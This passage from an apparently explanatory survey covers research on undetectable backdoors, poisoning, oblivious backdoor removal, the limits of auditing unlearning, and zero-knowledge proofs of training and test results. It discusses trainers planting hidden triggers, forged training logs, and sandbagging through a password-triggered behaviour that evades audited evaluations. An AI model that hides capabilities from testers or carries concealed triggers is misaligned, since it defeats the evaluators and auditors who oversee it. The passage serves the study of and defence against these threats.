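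Their other result holds even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. The malicious trainer runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the program starts from. To tell the tampered numbers from fair ones, the tester would have to solve hard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). For a second type of network, the tester would have to find a small, tightly connected group of nodes hidden in a large random graph.

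The stronger proof covers only two simple types of network, neither of which is a language model, and it assumes a trainer who intends to deceive. The hidden behavior is a switch that reverses a decision, which is much simpler than a skill such as replication. But Goldwasser and colleagues go further in one respect than Cohen did in his proof about viruses, because they describe specific networks on which every efficient detector fails, if their assumptions about computationally hard problems are true.

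Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison the training data has no such advantage. Suppose an attacker teaches a model its trigger by labelling 1,000 training examples as triggered or not. A defender with 1,000 similar labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises the trigger equally well. If the trigger rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the attacker's model. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when the rule relied on a hard cryptographic problem.

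Kaneko's defender needs examples of the trigger at work, which may not exist until someone has used it. The argument also covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting the backdoor or removing it. It doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, because their malicious trainer controls the random numbers or edits the model directly.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that remove some backdoors, even undetectable ones, without looking for them. The paper compares this to washing your hands without first checking them for germs.

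They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. Suppose that the numbers wrap round at 100, as minutes wrap round at 60, and that the program always gets 20 + 30 wrong. The user picks a random number, say 57, asks for 20 + 57 and 30 − 57, and gets 77 and 73. The user then asks for 77 + 73 and gets 50, the correct answer to 20 + 30, without ever giving the program that question. Each of the three questions depends on the random number, so each has only about a 15% chance of being one the program gets wrong, and the chance that all three answers are right is at least 55%. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

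This works because addition has a structure that lets the user rebuild one answer from the answers to random questions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. Their methods require the task to have the right structure, but they don't use the model's weights and assume nothing about the model beyond what a user can check, such as good average accuracy.

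The method doesn't carry over to agents because nobody has a formula of this kind for a good email reply or the right server command. It also works by repairing wrong answers, so it wouldn't stop an agent from copying itself when asked, because doing so is a correct response to the request. A related, practical approach is to distill a suppressed model into a fresh network. This doesn't require the developer to locate what should disappear, but it comes without a proof.

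### Why final weights don't prove what a model learned from

If outside tests can't show whether a model has a dangerous capability, its developer might instead try to prove that the model never learned from the dangerous material. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that the developer can't prove this from the final weights, because training on different data can produce the same weights.

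Training usually updates the weights using the average gradient of a small batch of examples. Suppose that, for one weight, a forbidden text has a gradient of 0.6 and the other text in its batch has a gradient of 0.2, so the average is 0.4. Two harmless texts with gradients of 0.5 and 0.3 have the same average and produce the same update. A developer who found such substitutes for every batch that contained the forbidden text could claim to have trained without it, and the weights would be consistent with that claim.

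In a real network the match has to hold for all the weights at once, so it's only approximate. Thudi and colleagues looked for substitutes in a small network that reads handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, they found substitutes that reproduced the update from a batch containing a chosen image with an error of around one in a million. Large batches matched better because their averages all lie close to the average over the whole dataset.

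A log of the training run doesn't solve the problem either. It lists the batches and includes weights saved at intervals, and an auditor can repeat some steps to check whether they lead from one saved version to the next. But the developer owns the log and could replace the batches listed in it with the substitute batches. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, so an auditor has to verify the procedure.

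*The Measure of Deception* (2025) disputes how easy forging is. It gives a bound on the share of data that could stand in for a given example, which shrinks like

ε^((d − r)/2)

where ε is the error that the auditor tolerates, d is the number of dimensions of the data, and r is roughly the number of directions in which the data can change without much effect on the gradient. If d − r is 100 and ε is 0.01, this comes to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The chance of finding a substitute at random is then negligible, but the paper makes an exception for data that someone has engineered for the purpose. A dishonest developer would do exactly that, so the result is more reassuring about coincidence than about fraud.

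Thudi and colleagues' argument matters less for capabilities than for privacy, because two models with identical weights can do the same things whatever data they were trained on. Training history matters to a person who wants their medical records out of a model, but a tester worried about replication needs to know what the model can do now. The argument still weakens any safety case that relies on training history, including a developer's claim to have filtered the data.

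### Proofs about training and about test results

Cryptography lets an auditor verify a procedure without the developer publishing everything. The developer first publishes a commitment, which locks in the weights or the data without revealing them. The developer then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show the auditor that a calculation on the committed weights or data was correct. *ZKPROV* (2025) distinguishes proofs about a model's outputs, about the training procedure and about the training data. Its method ties a model's answers to a dataset without proving every training step.

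*zkUnlearner* (2025) applies proofs of training to unlearning, but leaves approximate unlearning and stronger defences against forged data to future work. Most unlearning methods that developers use on language models are approximate, while *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes existing proofs as covering only full retraining. *ZK-APEX* adds that a dishonest developer could exploit the random choice of batches to obtain a valid-looking proof for a model that still encodes the deleted data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues similarly concluded that, for backdoors, proving the training program ran correctly isn't enough if the developer chose the random numbers, so the auditor has to supply them or be able to check that they are fair.

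Proving how a model was trained is still too slow to be practical for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of a modest image network. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

Their own system therefore proves a test result but not how the model was trained. The auditor decides what to measure, the developer commits to the weights, and the auditor chooses the test texts only after that. The developer then runs the model on them and proves that the committed weights produced the stated score. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove, and for a model with 13 billion they took 131 seconds. Checking a proof took less than half a second. These timings are for separate components on texts of 512 tokens, which are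 far shorter than an agent's working record.

Such a proof stops a developer from submitting a different model for testing or from tuning the model to the questions. It doesn't stop sandbagging. If the committed weights contain a behaviour that only a password triggers, the proof correctly certifies the low score they produce without the password, and the 3/n bound applies as before. A smaller problem is that Liang and colleagues carry out the proof on a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, which may not behave exactly like the version customers use.

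A complete proof of training would also certify that a particular program turned a particular dataset into these weights. An auditor could then search that dataset for dangerous texts and know that the developer had not trained the model on anything else. The proof would not rule out that the model learned to replicate from the remaining texts, which would almost certainly include ordinary server manuals. It also would not cover the agent's memory, its tools or any other model the agent could install.
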